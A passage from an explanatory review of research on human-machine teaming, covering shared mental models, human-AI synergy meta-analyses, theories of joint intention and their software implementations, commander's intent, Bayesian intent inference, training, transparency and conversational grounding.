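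The result may also have more ordinary explanations. The researchers tested the human teams and the teams with Alice in separate phases, and did not randomly assign people to the two kinds of team. Alice also flew using a desktop monitor instead of a headset, and an expert may choose speeds that are poorly suited to a beginner. Technical faults and dropouts removed 13 of the 23 human teams from the analysis but only one of the teams with Alice. The result is a warning about how people may react to a machine partner, but poor evidence about shared models.

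A study with real software agents had the opposite result. McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021), in *Who/What is My Teammate?*, ran 40 teams of three through a simulated emergency in which the members sent police, fire and hazardous-materials units around a city. Each team had zero to three software members, which did not communicate. People in mixed teams rated their team's shared understanding 58% lower than people in all-human teams did, yet the mixed teams scored higher, and the teams with no humans scored highest.

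McNeese and colleagues measured how much understanding people felt they shared, not how much they actually shared, and this feeling did not predict performance. Their software agents were also better at the task than the people were. A mixed team can therefore beat a human team without good teamwork, just by replacing a weak player with a strong one. To find out whether people and machines work well together, researchers also need to know how well the machine does alone.

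### Knowing when the machine will be wrong

Many mixed teams are simpler than a drone crew. A machine recommends an answer, and a person accepts or overrides it. Here the person's most useful knowledge about the machine is when it errs. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the line between the cases a machine gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. A short companion paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), defines the person's model of it as a function

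*m*: *x* → {T, F}

For each input *x*, the person's mental model, *m*, gives T if the person trusts the machine to get that input right and F if not. The model is perfect when it gives T for exactly the inputs the machine gets right. In practice it is never perfect, because people build it from limited experience and with limited memory.

Bansal and colleagues showed experimentally that three things affect how well people learn the boundary and how well the team then performs. The first is parsimony, or how simple the boundary is to describe. "It fails on photographs taken at dusk" is easier to learn than a rule with four conditions. The second is stochasticity, the degree to which the machine's errors vary with no pattern that the user can see, as when it fails on some dusk photographs and not others. The third is dimensionality, the number of features of the task that a user might have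 to consider. A slightly less accurate machine can therefore be more useful than the most accurate one if its errors are easier to predict.

An improvement can therefore also do harm. Suppose a program judges whether each of the drone crew's photographs is usable. Of 100 photographs, 60 were taken in daylight and 40 at dusk. The old version is right about all the daylight ones and 20 of the dusk ones, so it is 80% accurate. The photographer has learned where it makes mistakes, and so accepts its judgment on the daylight photographs and inspects the dusk ones personally, getting 36 right. Together they get 96 right.

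An update then raises the program's accuracy to 90%. The program now gets 36 of the dusk photographs right, but only 54 of the daylight ones. The photographer still accepts its verdicts in daylight, six of which are now wrong, and still gets 36 right at dusk. The team's score drops from 96 to 90, although the program has improved by ten points. The photographer won't easily learn a new rule if the six daylight errors have nothing obvious in common. The companion paper therefore recommends that developers check updates for compatibility with what users already expect, as well as for accuracy. Developers can train a new version to avoid errors on cases that the old one handled correctly, even if this somewhat reduces overall accuracy.

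In this work, the person learns about the machine, but the machine neither has nor needs knowledge of the person. The work supports the claim that accurate expectations help, which is a large part of the theory of shared mental models, but it doesn't test whether both sides must have them.

### When is the combination better than either alone?

When a person can override a machine's answers, the team does better than the machine alone only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce. Suppose the machine is right in 80 cases out of 100. If the person corrects 10 of its 20 errors but wrongly overrides 12 of its correct answers, the team gets 80 + 10 − 12 = 78 cases right, two fewer than the machine alone.

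This gets harder as machines improve. If the machine is right 95 times out of 100, a person who wrongly overrides 6% of its correct answers adds more errors than they could remove by catching all of its mistakes. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) develops a probabilistic version of this argument, in which synergy (the combination outperforming both the person and the machine) depends on each correcting the other's errors. In tests of the framework on seven clinical datasets, synergy was possible but far from guaranteed.

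In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.23. *Confirmation bias* (2025), summarising that work, notes that the losses came in tasks that called for a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear overall effect in either direction, which might have meant that newer AI was closing the gap.

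A much larger update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), suggests otherwise. It used AI agents to find and code experiments with generative AI, and by October 2026 it had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Working with AI improved people's performance by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 70% of people working alone. But the person and the AI together still scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone.

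That second figure is less certain than the first. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and the gap shrank to 0.20 when Vaccaro and colleagues removed the outliers. The comparison also sets a high standard, because the analyst picks the better performer after seeing the scores, which someone deciding how to organise the work can't always do. The checks on the AI agents' coding were also small. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of experiments, mostly on different kinds of AI, produced results in the same direction.

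Results vary a good deal around the average, and much of the variation depends on who is better at the task. In the 2024 analysis, combinations tended to beat both parties when the person was the stronger of the two. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes that human involvement often made things worse when the AI was stronger. The newer analysis found that people gained most from AI when the AI was stronger. These findings are compatible. For example, a weak chess player gains a great deal from a strong engine's advice, but the engine would still do better alone.

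Giving the person and the AI different parts of the task seems to help. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work this way did better when measured against people alone and against the better of the person or the AI working alone. Each may have done what it was good at, or they may have had fewer chances to make each other's answers worse. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, because they tested many such features and the studies differed in other ways.

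The meta-analyses record only performance, so they do not show whether the successful combinations had shared models. The 2026 one also excludes experiments in which a person plays the machine, which leaves out the drone crews' belief experiment and the spacecraft teams. Its most relevant finding is that people improved more when the AI explained its answers. An explanation might give them a better model of the machine or just persuade them to accept what it recommends.

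*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the experiments from the 2024 meta-analysis, comparing studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out with studies that did not. Explanations were associated with synergy when participants also got this feedback, and with losses when they did not. This would make sense if people need to see the machine succeed and fail before they can judge which of its explanations to believe. Most of the experiments gave no feedback, so the averages may understate what people can do with a machine they know well. The paper describes the benefit of feedback as tentative, and it infers learning from the design of the studies, without measuring what participants had learned.

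## What is shared intent, and how can a machine come to share it?

A person who knows when a machine makes mistakes can judge when to rely on it, but the two also need shared intent to ensure that they pursue the same goal and tell each other when it changes. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked mostly on the commitment that shared intent involves, while armies have worked mostly on the understanding of purpose.

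### Why a common goal is not enough

In 1995 and 1996, programmers at the University of Southern California ran software pilots in a company of simulated attack helicopters. The pilots had the same mission, and the programmers had written coordination plans for the situations they expected. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* lists nine breakdowns that happened anyway. After one fight ended abnormally, the commander flew home alone and left the others at the battle position. In another run, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle on the route but told nobody, so the company planned a long detour to avoid it.

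None of these pilots had a goal that conflicted with its teammates' goals. Teammates who want the same thing can still get in each other's way. Suppose the drone crew's pilot and photographer both notice that the aircraft is too high for a good picture. The pilot descends and the photographer zooms in. Either change would have worked alone, but together they produce a close-up of one corner of the target.

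Teamwork requires a common goal as well as coordination. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) contrast ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate through signs and rules, but only the convoy's drivers have decided to do something together. According to *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990), the convoy's members are also aware of the state of the group's effort as a whole and care about it. The helicopter commander kept track only of its own part.

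### Three accounts of acting together

The philosopher Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, starts from the way one person plans. Someone who decides to visit a sister in Boston next month can leave the trip from the airport for later. The partial plan still does some work, because it creates a need for a plane ticket and rules out a ticket to Paris. Two people share an intention when their partial plans connect in the right way. If they are to travel to Boston together, five conditions are enough:

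- Each intends that they both make the trip.
- Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other into the boot of a car.
- Each intends it to happen through subplans that mesh, and through each responding to what the other does in ways that serve the trip.
- Each will keep the intention if, but only if, the other does, other things being equal.
- All of this is largely out in the open between them.

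Subplans mesh when the parties can carry them all out together. The subplans of the descending pilot and the zooming photographer did not mesh, though each was sensible. Subplans can mesh even when the parties' motives differ, as when two people share the trip to Boston for entirely different reasons.

Cohen and Levesque define the commitment more formally, as a joint persistent goal. In Tambe's statement of the theory, a team Θ has a joint persistent goal to bring about *p*, written JPG(Θ, *p*, *q*), when three conditions hold:

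1. The members mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
2. They mutually know that they all want it to become true.
3. They mutually believe that each of them will hold *p* as a "weak goal" until they mutually know that it is achieved, impossible or irrelevant.

Mutual belief means that everyone believes something, believes that everyone else believes it, and so on. The letter *q* is the reason for pursuing *p*, so *p* becomes irrelevant if *q* is false. A member holds *p* as a weak goal in either of two situations. Normally, the member believes that *p* is not yet true and wants it to be. Otherwise, the member has privately discovered that *p* is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, and is committed to making this mutually believed. A member who makes such a discovery can therefore stop pursuing the goal but must still tell the others, which would have stopped the commander from leaving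 in silence.

The computer scientists Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus developed a third account, SharedPlans. It adds to the ordinary intention *to* do something an intention *that* something happen. A member can have this second kind of intention about a teammate's action or the whole group's. In a full SharedPlan, the members mutually believe that they each intend that the group succeed, and they agree on the steps. For each step, some person or subgroup has a plan for doing it. The others need not know that plan, but they must believe that it exists and intend that it work. For example, the navigator can leave the camera settings to the photographer but has a reason to help if the photographer runs into trouble.

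Teams rarely have a full SharedPlan. Usually some steps are undecided, or some tasks have nobody to do them. Members then intend that someone do the unclaimed tasks, which gives each of them a reason to volunteer or find somebody else.

### What happens when the target is cancelled

Suppose the drone is two minutes from its next target when headquarters tells only the navigator that it no longer wants the picture.

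On Bratman's account, the navigator still intends that the crew complete its mission through subplans that mesh. The pilot's subplan is to descend toward a target that the navigator has abandoned, so their subplans no longer mesh. A navigator who noticed this and kept quiet would be irrational, because keeping quiet would frustrate the navigator's own intention, but would not necessarily break an obligation to the rest of the crew. Bratman accepts that shared intentions often come with obligations, for instance when people have exchanged promises, but denies that they must.

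A joint persistent goal gives a more direct answer. Here *p* is a usable picture and *q* is that headquarters wants one. Since *q* is now false, the navigator can stop working toward the picture but must make the cancellation mutually believed. One message may not be enough, so the navigator should wait for acknowledgements and resend it if none arrive. Practical systems have to settle for less than mutual belief, because when any message might get lost, whoever sends the last acknowledgement can't know that it arrived, no matter how many are exchanged.

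Under SharedPlans, the navigator decides to send the same message by reasoning about what comes next. The navigator intends that the crew photograph the next target, and they can't start on it until the pilot and photographer know that they have finished with this one. By the same reasoning, the pilot will need the new route and the exit point from the restricted zone, so the navigator sends these too. A joint persistent goal requires only the news of the cancellation. The drawback of SharedPlans is that a program would have to do this extra reasoning while the aircraft is still flying toward the wrong place.

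The accounts differ more clearly if the cancelled picture was the last thing the crew had to do together. The crew then has little left to coordinate, so on Bratman's account only ordinary decency or a promise gives the navigator a reason to tell the others. The joint persistent goal still requires the message. That makes it the safer specification for a machine, because a program won't send the message out of courtesy unless its designers provided for that.

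### Putting the theories into software

Tambe rebuilt the helicopter pilots using a system called STEAM, which is based on joint persistent goals and borrows the layered structure of SharedPlans. STEAM labels each activity as belonging to one pilot, a subteam or the whole team. Before a team activity starts, the leader broadcasts a request and waits for every member to confirm, repeating the request if some don't. Each pilot keeps its own record of the team's mutual beliefs and can end a team activity only by updating that record, which normally means telling the others.

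STEAM also represents how an activity depends on the roles within it. Waiting at the holding point makes sense only with a scout ahead and a company behind. If the scout crashes, the other pilots infer that the activity can't succeed, look for a substitute, and go home if there isn't one. An attack can continue as long as one member can still fight, so it fails only when everyone has run out of ammunition. With these additions, the software avoided almost all of the earlier breakdowns, including the nine on the list.

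The programmers wrote 283 general rules for teamwork, none of which mentioned helicopters attacking tanks. A second team, made up of transport helicopters and their escorts, used all of them and needed no new coordination rules. A simulated football team could use only 38% of the rules, because its players were poor at recognising what their own teammates were doing.

Telling everyone everything is expensive, and in a hostile area it can be dangerous. STEAM therefore compares the expected value of sending a message with that of staying silent. Let *B* be the benefit to the team of ending an activity in good order, *c* the cost of a message, *m* the penalty if teammates fail to coordinate, and τ the probability that they don't already know. Sending is worth *B* − *c*, and silence is worth *B* − τ*m*. A pilot should therefore send the message when

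τ*m* > *c*

Suppose a message costs the drone crew 2 points, and flying on to a cancelled target costs 50. Even if the navigator is 90% sure that the others have heard, τ is 0.1 and the expected loss from silence is 5, so the message is worth sending. If the news is only that the aircraft has passed a waypoint, and confusion about it would cost 5 points, the expected loss is 0.5 and the navigator should stay quiet. (STEAM did not use numbers this precise. Its values were low, medium and high, and its designers supplied the costs.)

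The news itself may be doubtful. If δ is the probability that the goal really has ended and *n* is the nuisance of a false alarm, the rule becomes

δτ*m* > *c* + (1 − δ)*n*

Suppose a garbled transmission leads the navigator to think there is a 30% chance that the target is off. Nobody else heard it, so τ is 1, and the penalty for a false alarm is 30 points. The left side is 15 and the right side is 2 + 21 = 23, so the navigator should not announce a cancellation. For such cases, STEAM has a weaker message that warns that the goal is under threat. It helps less but causes no nuisance if the suspicion is wrong.

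Tambe tested the rule with three versions of a four-helicopter team under six sets of conditions. The version that weighed the drawbacks of communicating completed its mission in all six. It sent fewer messages when those drawbacks were greater and more when visibility was poor. A version that always communicated also completed the mission, but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. With more than six helicopters, its simulation could no longer run in real time. A version that sent only the most critical messages got stuck on the way to the battle position.

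In the transport task, the near-silent team managed with one or two messages until the experimenters made the transports arrive late. The balanced team had been sending more than that task needed. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, later found that this was a general tendency, with STEAM communicating too much in a significant range of settings. They also show why designers accept such rules of thumb. If messages carry no penalty, finding the best possible behaviour for a team is in a class of problems called PSPACE-complete. If members can't communicate at all, it is NEXP-complete, which researchers believe to be much harder.

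All the teammates in these tests were programs that followed the same rules. A person would not have run the confirmation procedure every time, and would have had sources of information other than those STEAM assumes when it estimates τ.

### Stating the purpose

STEAM's pilots could tell each other that a plan had failed, but their designers had to specify in advance what would count as success. Armies communicate purpose through a method called commander's intent. *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes it as a short written statement of an operation's purpose, its key tasks and the conditions that define the end state. Subordinates can depart from the plan as long as their actions still serve that intent, a practice the army calls disciplined initiative.

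For example, the drone crew might have orders to photograph a bridge from the east. If cloud covers that side, a crew that has only the order must report failure. If the order also includes the reason, that a convoy has to know by noon whether the bridge will carry trucks, the crew can photograph it from the west instead, and it knows that even a perfect picture at one o'clock would be too late.

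This works less reliably than the doctrine suggests. Holder describes a field experiment by Shattuck in which battalion commanders wrote orders with intent statements and their company commanders planned from those orders. The company commanders then received reports that the situation had changed. In one, something blocked their mission but the larger purpose was still achievable, and in the other, they had finished early and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders judged that only 17 of the 32 responses matched their intent, and that 6 of those 17 were not very good matches. Officers who had worked together longer did not do significantly better. Some pairs disagreed about what basic terms such as "delay" meant, and such disagreements can go unnoticed until someone acts on them.

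The wording of an intent statement can help people share the intent. Winner and colleagues (2007) compared statements that prescribed particular courses of action with statements that gave priorities, such as how to weigh risk against cost. People who received the priorities interpreted the intent more similarly and adapted better. This is encouraging for building machines that share intent, because a designer can write down priorities more easily than a feel for what the commander would want.

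But even a good statement of intent relies on unwritten knowledge. Soldiers interpret it through years of shared training, and Holder reports the argument that people with less background in common need more explicit instructions to reach the same understanding. In 2017 Holder did not expect robots to use much of this unwritten knowledge in the near term. Language models have since been trained on a great deal of written doctrine and general knowledge, but they lack the experience of serving in an army. Users who give instructions to software agents must also decide how much to spell out.

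Holder also sorts what a robot might do with an instruction into seven types:

| Type | Example | What the robot must work out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic command | Carry this from A to B | The exact path |
| 2. Ambiguous reference | Go behind the parked car | Which car, and behind from whose viewpoint |
| 3. Performance condition | Go there undetected | Who could see it, and from where |
| 4. Determining the task | Search these buildings for threats | What counts as a threat and where to look |
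| 5. Adapting the assignment | Break off a search to help a casualty | Whether things have changed enough, and what now comes first |
| 6. Several people | Take requests from a whole squad | Whose input is relevant, and which request has priority |
| 7. No regular human input | Work toward an end state alone | Which of its possible tasks would serve it best |

Only types 4 and above test intent, because in the first three the person has already said what to do. If the drone's pilot program worked at type 1, it would keep flying to the cancelled target until someone gave it a new command. At type 5, it could learn that headquarters no longer wanted the picture and infer that it should not descend. The types don't form a strict progression, since a robot could take very simple commands from several people at once. Holder offers the scale as a guide for developers and does not test any robots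 against it.

### What a wingman would need to know

A pilot's intent covers more than a goal. To find out what an uncrewed wingman would have to understand, researchers reviewed eight documents on uncrewed aircraft and interviewed seven Swedish specialists. Four were experienced fighter pilots, one operated uncrewed aircraft from the ground, and two were experts on such aircraft. Each talked through a reconnaissance mission set around 2040, in a period between peace and war. The researchers sorted the answers into six levels:

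- **Frames:** what kind of situation this is.
- **Effects:** the main goals, which were to complete the mission, avoid accidents, and protect people and information from deliberate threats.
- **Values:** priorities and limits, such as acceptable risk, workload and the rules of engagement.
- **Generic:** plans, standard procedures and contingency plans.
- **Implementation:** the activities themselves, such as flying, navigating and communicating.
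- **Physical:** the aircraft, data links, weather and terrain.

The higher levels explain why a pilot does something, and the lower levels explain how. The researchers then asked the specialists about two events. They agreed about the first, in which a ground operator transfers control of the wingman to the fighter pilot at a planned meeting point. They would use the flight plans to find the wingman, confirm its identity and condition, probably by radio with the operator, and monitor the strength of the data link. They also wanted the option to refuse or cancel the transfer, and to check that it had worked before continuing.

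In the second event, the data link to the wingman fails without warning during the search. If the link stayed down, four of the seven would continue the mission and follow the wingman on radar, as long as it kept to its search plan. The two experts on uncrewed aircraft would want the wingman to abandon the mission and land, or crash in a designated zone, to protect people on the ground. One fighter pilot was willing to destroy it to protect the information on board.

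The seven interviews are enough to show that the situation alone does not determine the intent, though they can't show how common each view is among pilots. The specialists imagined the same mission and the same failure, but their intents differed because some saw the failure as a routine nuisance, some as a danger to the public and one as a security risk. A wingman that had learned only what pilots usually do would have tried to continue the search while its own pilot prepared to shoot it down. Since neither can ask the other once the link is gone, they would have to settle their priorities before take-off.

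### Inferring intent from behaviour

When nobody has stated an intent, a machine can try to infer it from what a person does. The basic method uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each possible goal according to how well that goal predicts the person's behaviour.

Suppose a wingman considers two targets, A and B, equally likely. The pilot then makes a turn that has a probability of 0.6 if the pilot wants A and 0.2 if the pilot wants B. The updated probability of A is

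P(A | turn) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

If the pilot makes a second such turn, the wingman starts from 0.75 and gets

(0.6 × 0.75) / (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9

Each turn triples the odds in favour of A, from 1:1 to 3:1 and then 9:1. This assumes the second turn is separate evidence. If it only completes the manoeuvre that the first began, the wingman has counted the same evidence twice and is too confident.

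The method also assumes that the pilot's goal stays the same. Suppose headquarters now cancels A and the pilot heads for B, making turns that are three times as likely for B as for A. The wingman needs to see two such turns to get back to even odds between A and B. It could have learned of the change at once from a single message, so a machine that can infer intent still benefits from teammates who announce it.

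A more serious failure occurs when the true goal is not on the list. Suppose the pilot is low on fuel and is turning for home. The wingman's probabilities for the two targets must still add up to 100%, so it assigns 90% to A. Then the pilot does something that has only a 5% probability under either target. Bayes' rule compares the goals only with each other, and the action was equally unlikely under both, so the probability of A stays at 90%.

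One remedy is to add "something else" to the list of goals. It could start with a probability of 0.1, leaving 0.45 each for A and B, and the machine could assume that an unknown goal would produce any of these moves half the time. After the two turns, A would be at about 0.79 and "something else" at 0.12. After the odd move, "something else" would rise to 0.58, and the wingman would have good reason to ask. The assumed figure of one half is hard to justify, because nobody can say how a person with an unknown goal will behave. A designer can also have the machine raise an alarm whenever every goal on its list makes the person's behaviour improbable.

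Sharing the pilot's intent takes more than inferring it correctly, since an enemy aircraft could use the same calculation to work out where the pilot is going. The wingman must also be committed to the goal, and the pilot must be able to tell that it is. *Navigating Team Cognition* proposes making this visible with a display called Goal Terrain, which would show people and machines the same goals, the progress toward them and the projected results. The display is a concept, with no test results so far.

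### Can a machine be committed to anything?

Some philosophers would say that a machine cannot share intent because it has no intentions. John Searle held that when people act together, each has a special kind of intention, of the form "we intend". According to *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, he considered this kind of intention biologically primitive and impossible to reduce to anything simpler. If he was right, a program could at best imitate a teammate.

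Bratman's theory gives a reason to doubt that teamwork needs anything so special, since it builds shared intention out of ordinary individual plans. Bratman also allows that different psychological mechanisms might serve the same function as his five conditions, and that much of what people intend may be only implicit in how they are disposed to respond. He writes about human beings and does not extend the argument to software. But if an intention's function is what matters, a machine performs much of that function when it keeps to a goal, adjusts its subplans to fit its teammates' and reports when the goal no longer applies.

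Pynadath and Tambe go further and define a team only by its common goal, which all the members pursue selflessly. In their view, joint commitment and mutual belief have no value in themselves, and a designer should include them only where they improve the team's results. The helicopter programs support this view for coordination, since they stopped abandoning each other once their rules required them to confirm and report, whatever inner life they lacked. Their designers could guarantee selflessness by writing the rules, but a developer who trains a neural network can be less sure that it has acquired the intended goal and no other.

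Machines still lack one part of human commitment. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes joint commitment as entitling each partner to rebuke the other for not doing their part. A photographer can rebuke a pilot program, but the program owes nobody an explanation and loses nothing by failing. If such obligations are essential to shared intention, as some philosophers have argued against Bratman, then machines don't share intent in the full sense.

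But for coordination, the photographer mainly needs to count on the program, and people count on each other for reasons besides the threat of rebuke. So the reply that behaviour is enough seems right, provided the behaviour holds up in situations the designers did not foresee. A few successful missions can't establish that. The first helicopter pilots worked well in early demonstrations, with two or three aircraft and few enemies, but broke down when the missions became more complicated.

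## How is shared understanding built and kept up to date?

The helicopter pilots could keep each other informed because their programmers had given them all the same rules. A person and a machine don't start with the same rules, so they have to build an understanding of each other and revise it as the work changes. People do this by training together, watching each other and talking, and researchers have tried to reproduce all three with machines.

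### Preparation

A person can get to know a machine by reading about it or by practising with it. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a surveillance game. Each of 60 people flew one aircraft while a program flew another, and the pair scored points for identifying targets and their weapons. Identifying a weapon meant flying within its range, and the program's aircraft could take more damage, so it made sense to let the program identify most of the weapons. The person could let the program set its own priorities, set them for it, or steer it directly.

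Twenty people read a six-page document about how the program planned its route and chose targets, and what it did well and badly. Another 20 had a practice round with it. The remaining 20 learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes each.

The average scores were almost identical: 1,287 for the readers, 1,295 for the practice group and 1,275 for the unprepared group. But both prepared groups sent the program after weapons more often, especially in the first two rounds, while the unprepared group began to do this only later. The readers relied too heavily on what they had correctly learned about the program, and tended to give it all the dangerous work. This reliably earned them about 1,300 points, but they missed the bonus for finishing early because the program could not identify every weapon in time by itself.

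People in the practice group were more willing to let the program set its own priorities. Several people in the other groups avoided that mode because they didn't understand it and didn't want to experiment when points were at stake. Eight of the readers said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read. In interviews, participants said it helped most to know how the program made decisions and what it was good at. Most found its exact formulas too complicated to use during play.

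The experiment provides less evidence on whether preparation improved people's mental models. On a three-question quiz about what the program would do next, the two prepared groups averaged about 1.85 correct answers and the unprepared group 1.50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experience with AI did not clearly help. Within the prepared groups, people with AI experience averaged 1.45 correct answers and those without it averaged 2.11, perhaps because the experienced people assumed that this program worked like others they knew. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document, guided practice and free experimentation. That seems sensible, but no group in the experiment received all three.

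Training can also change how a whole crew communicates. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, trained 30 drone crews, each with two participants and a hidden experimenter who played a computer pilot. Every crew had a 40-minute training mission and then flew five more missions, with things going wrong in the last four. Ten crews had ordinary training, and the others had one of two special kinds:

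- **Coordination training.** During the training mission, the pilot waited only 20 seconds, instead of the usual 60, before sending or requesting information about a target. Slides also showed the crew what information each member had and encouraged them to pass it on.
- **Trust-calibration training.** The researchers told the crew that the pilot was still in development, made mistakes and needed persistence. During the training mission, the pilot responded late and a researcher told the crew to send the message again.

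After coordination training, crews volunteered more information relative to what they requested than either of the other groups. They handled targets more efficiently than the crews with ordinary training and overcame more of the failures in which the pilot misunderstood or misbehaved. These gains came from one mission with a prompter pilot and a few extra slides. But the crews did no better when screens or message links failed, where Johnson and colleagues had expected the training to help. Those failures required something new, such as sending a message through another teammate, and the crews had practised only the routine exchange.

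Trust-calibration training did less, and crews who received it were no better than the ordinary crews at overcoming the pilot's failures. People can know that a teammate will fail without knowing what to do when it does. When asked after the last mission whether they trusted the pilot, these crews gave the highest ratings, although there was no difference on a longer questionnaire. Trust also had little chance to matter in this task, because only the pilot could fly the aircraft and the crew had to work with it whether they trusted it or not.

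This experiment comes close to settling whether a crew's success depends on its messages or its knowledge. Changing the timing of one scripted teammate, the pilot, seems to have altered how the whole crew communicated, and the effect lasted after the pilot returned to its normal timing. That favours the theory that success depends on interaction, but the slides also taught these crews who had which information, so they had better knowledge as well.

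### Displays

Preparation can't tell anyone what a machine is doing at a particular moment. A display can. Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and her colleagues divided the information that a machine might show into three levels of "transparency", modelled on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. If the drone's pilot program had such a display, it might show:

1. **What it is doing and plans to do:** descending to 1,500 feet.
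2. **Why:** the photographer's lens can't get a sharp picture from higher up.
3. **What it expects to happen:** it will reach that height 20 seconds before the target, with a small risk of cloud.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, participants commanded a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles with help from a program that recommended a best and a second-best plan for each mission. Every participant worked at three levels of transparency, so the researchers could compare the same person's decisions with more and less information.

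Experiments like this need separate scores for correct acceptances and correct rejections. If the program's top plan is right in six missions out of ten, someone who always follows it correctly accepts all six right plans but fails to reject the four wrong ones. A display that only makes the program more persuasive will push people toward this pattern. To raise both scores, the display has to help people tell good plans from bad ones.

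The army's experiments seem to have achieved this. According to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, people who saw more of the program's reasoning and predictions were better both at accepting its correct plans and at rejecting its incorrect ones. This is stronger evidence than the finding that people improve more when an AI explains its answers, since persuasion alone could produce that improvement. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) also report in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that performance consistently improved with transparency across their studies. They found that people judged the more transparent programs more trustworthy too, which is good only if the programs deserved that trust.

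More information also takes longer to read. Scali and Macredie argue in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency* that a display that works in quiet conditions can fail in busy ones, because a person's capacity stays fixed while the amount to explain grows. The machine must then compress the information or leave some out. They imagine a navigator program directing a human driver to different locations. When there are few locations, the program can give the exact position of each and the planned order of visits. When new ones arrive faster than the driver can follow, it could switch to showing which areas have the most locations, plus the exact position of the next stop.

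The driver would have to practise with both pictures beforehand and notice when the program changed from one to the other. Otherwise the switch itself could confuse the driver. Scali and Macredie offer this as an untested hypothesis, but the surveillance game gives it a little support, since players had no use for the program's formulas once the clock was running.

### Conversation

A display can show a new altitude limit without anyone knowing whether the photographer has understood it. In conversation, people check whether they have been understood, which the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan called grounding. As Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) explain in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, one person presents something, and the other acknowledges it, asks what it means or corrects it. Once both accept it, it becomes part of their common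 ground and they can build on it.

People build shared understanding only as far as their purpose requires. They also try to limit their combined effort, often by sending a rough message and fixing it if necessary. A navigator might write that the next target is "a low one", and the pilot might ask whether that means below 2,000 feet. This can take less work than composing a message that nobody could misread. It also makes later messages shorter, because both then know what "a low one" means.

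Grounding fails if one side assumes an understanding that isn't there. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Shaikh and colleagues had language models write the next turn in existing conversations. The models checked understanding and acknowledged the other speaker less often than people did, and appeared to assume common ground.

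The benchmark from Poelitz and colleagues tests what happens when a person and a model act on what they tell each other. One of them, the helper, sees a pattern made of four puzzle pieces. The other, the worker, has 24 pieces, many of them similar, and has to recreate the pattern from the helper's typed instructions. In half the pairs, the helper could see the worker's progress. Forty people each did a practice puzzle and four real ones with GPT-4.1, half of them as helper and half as worker. The same pieces reappeared in new arrangements, so a pair that agreed on names for them could save effort later.

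Pairs with GPT-4.1 completed more puzzles correctly when the helper could see the worker's progress, as human pairs had in earlier research, but they did not get more accurate with practice. They also differed from human pairs when they lost the shared view and had more need to check. Human pairs had talked and checked more, while the pairs with GPT-4.1 used about as many words as before and made fewer clarifications and corrections.

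In the logs, when one worker asked whether a piece was in the right place, the model replied that it couldn't see the worker's progress and went on to the next piece. In another session, a person told the model to rotate a piece and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle. People did most of the adapting. They shortened "the piece with a spiral pattern" to "the spiral", while the model kept describing pieces in full. Some even began to use the ID numbers that the software had assigned to the pieces, because the model mentioned them.

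The comparison with human pairs is loose because the experiment included none, and much of the earlier research used speech, which makes it easier to interrupt and check understanding. GPT-4.1 is also an old model by now, and Poelitz and colleagues expect other models to behave differently. People can also cause poor grounding. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI.

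### Detecting a mismatch

A third party might notice a misunderstanding that both teammates miss. A program that watches them both can infer what each is trying to do and check whether the two plans are compatible. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic*, built an AI coach that works this way.

The coach, Socratic, builds on the same use of Bayes' rule as a wingman that infers a pilot's target. That simpler version treated the pilot's goal as fixed, so it was slow to detect a change. Socratic models both how a person with a given intention acts and how likely they are to switch to another intention.

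The second part makes a large difference. Suppose that the wingman is 90% sure the pilot wants target A, but that pilots change targets 20% of the time between one turn and the next. Before it sees the next turn, its confidence in A should already fall to

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

If the pilot then makes a turn with a probability of 0.6 under B and 0.2 under A, the probability of A becomes

(0.2 × 0.74) / (0.2 × 0.74 + 0.6 × 0.26) = 0.148 / 0.304 ≈ 0.49

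The wingman's estimate returns to roughly even odds after one turn instead of two, but it can never become as certain when the pilot doesn't change plans.

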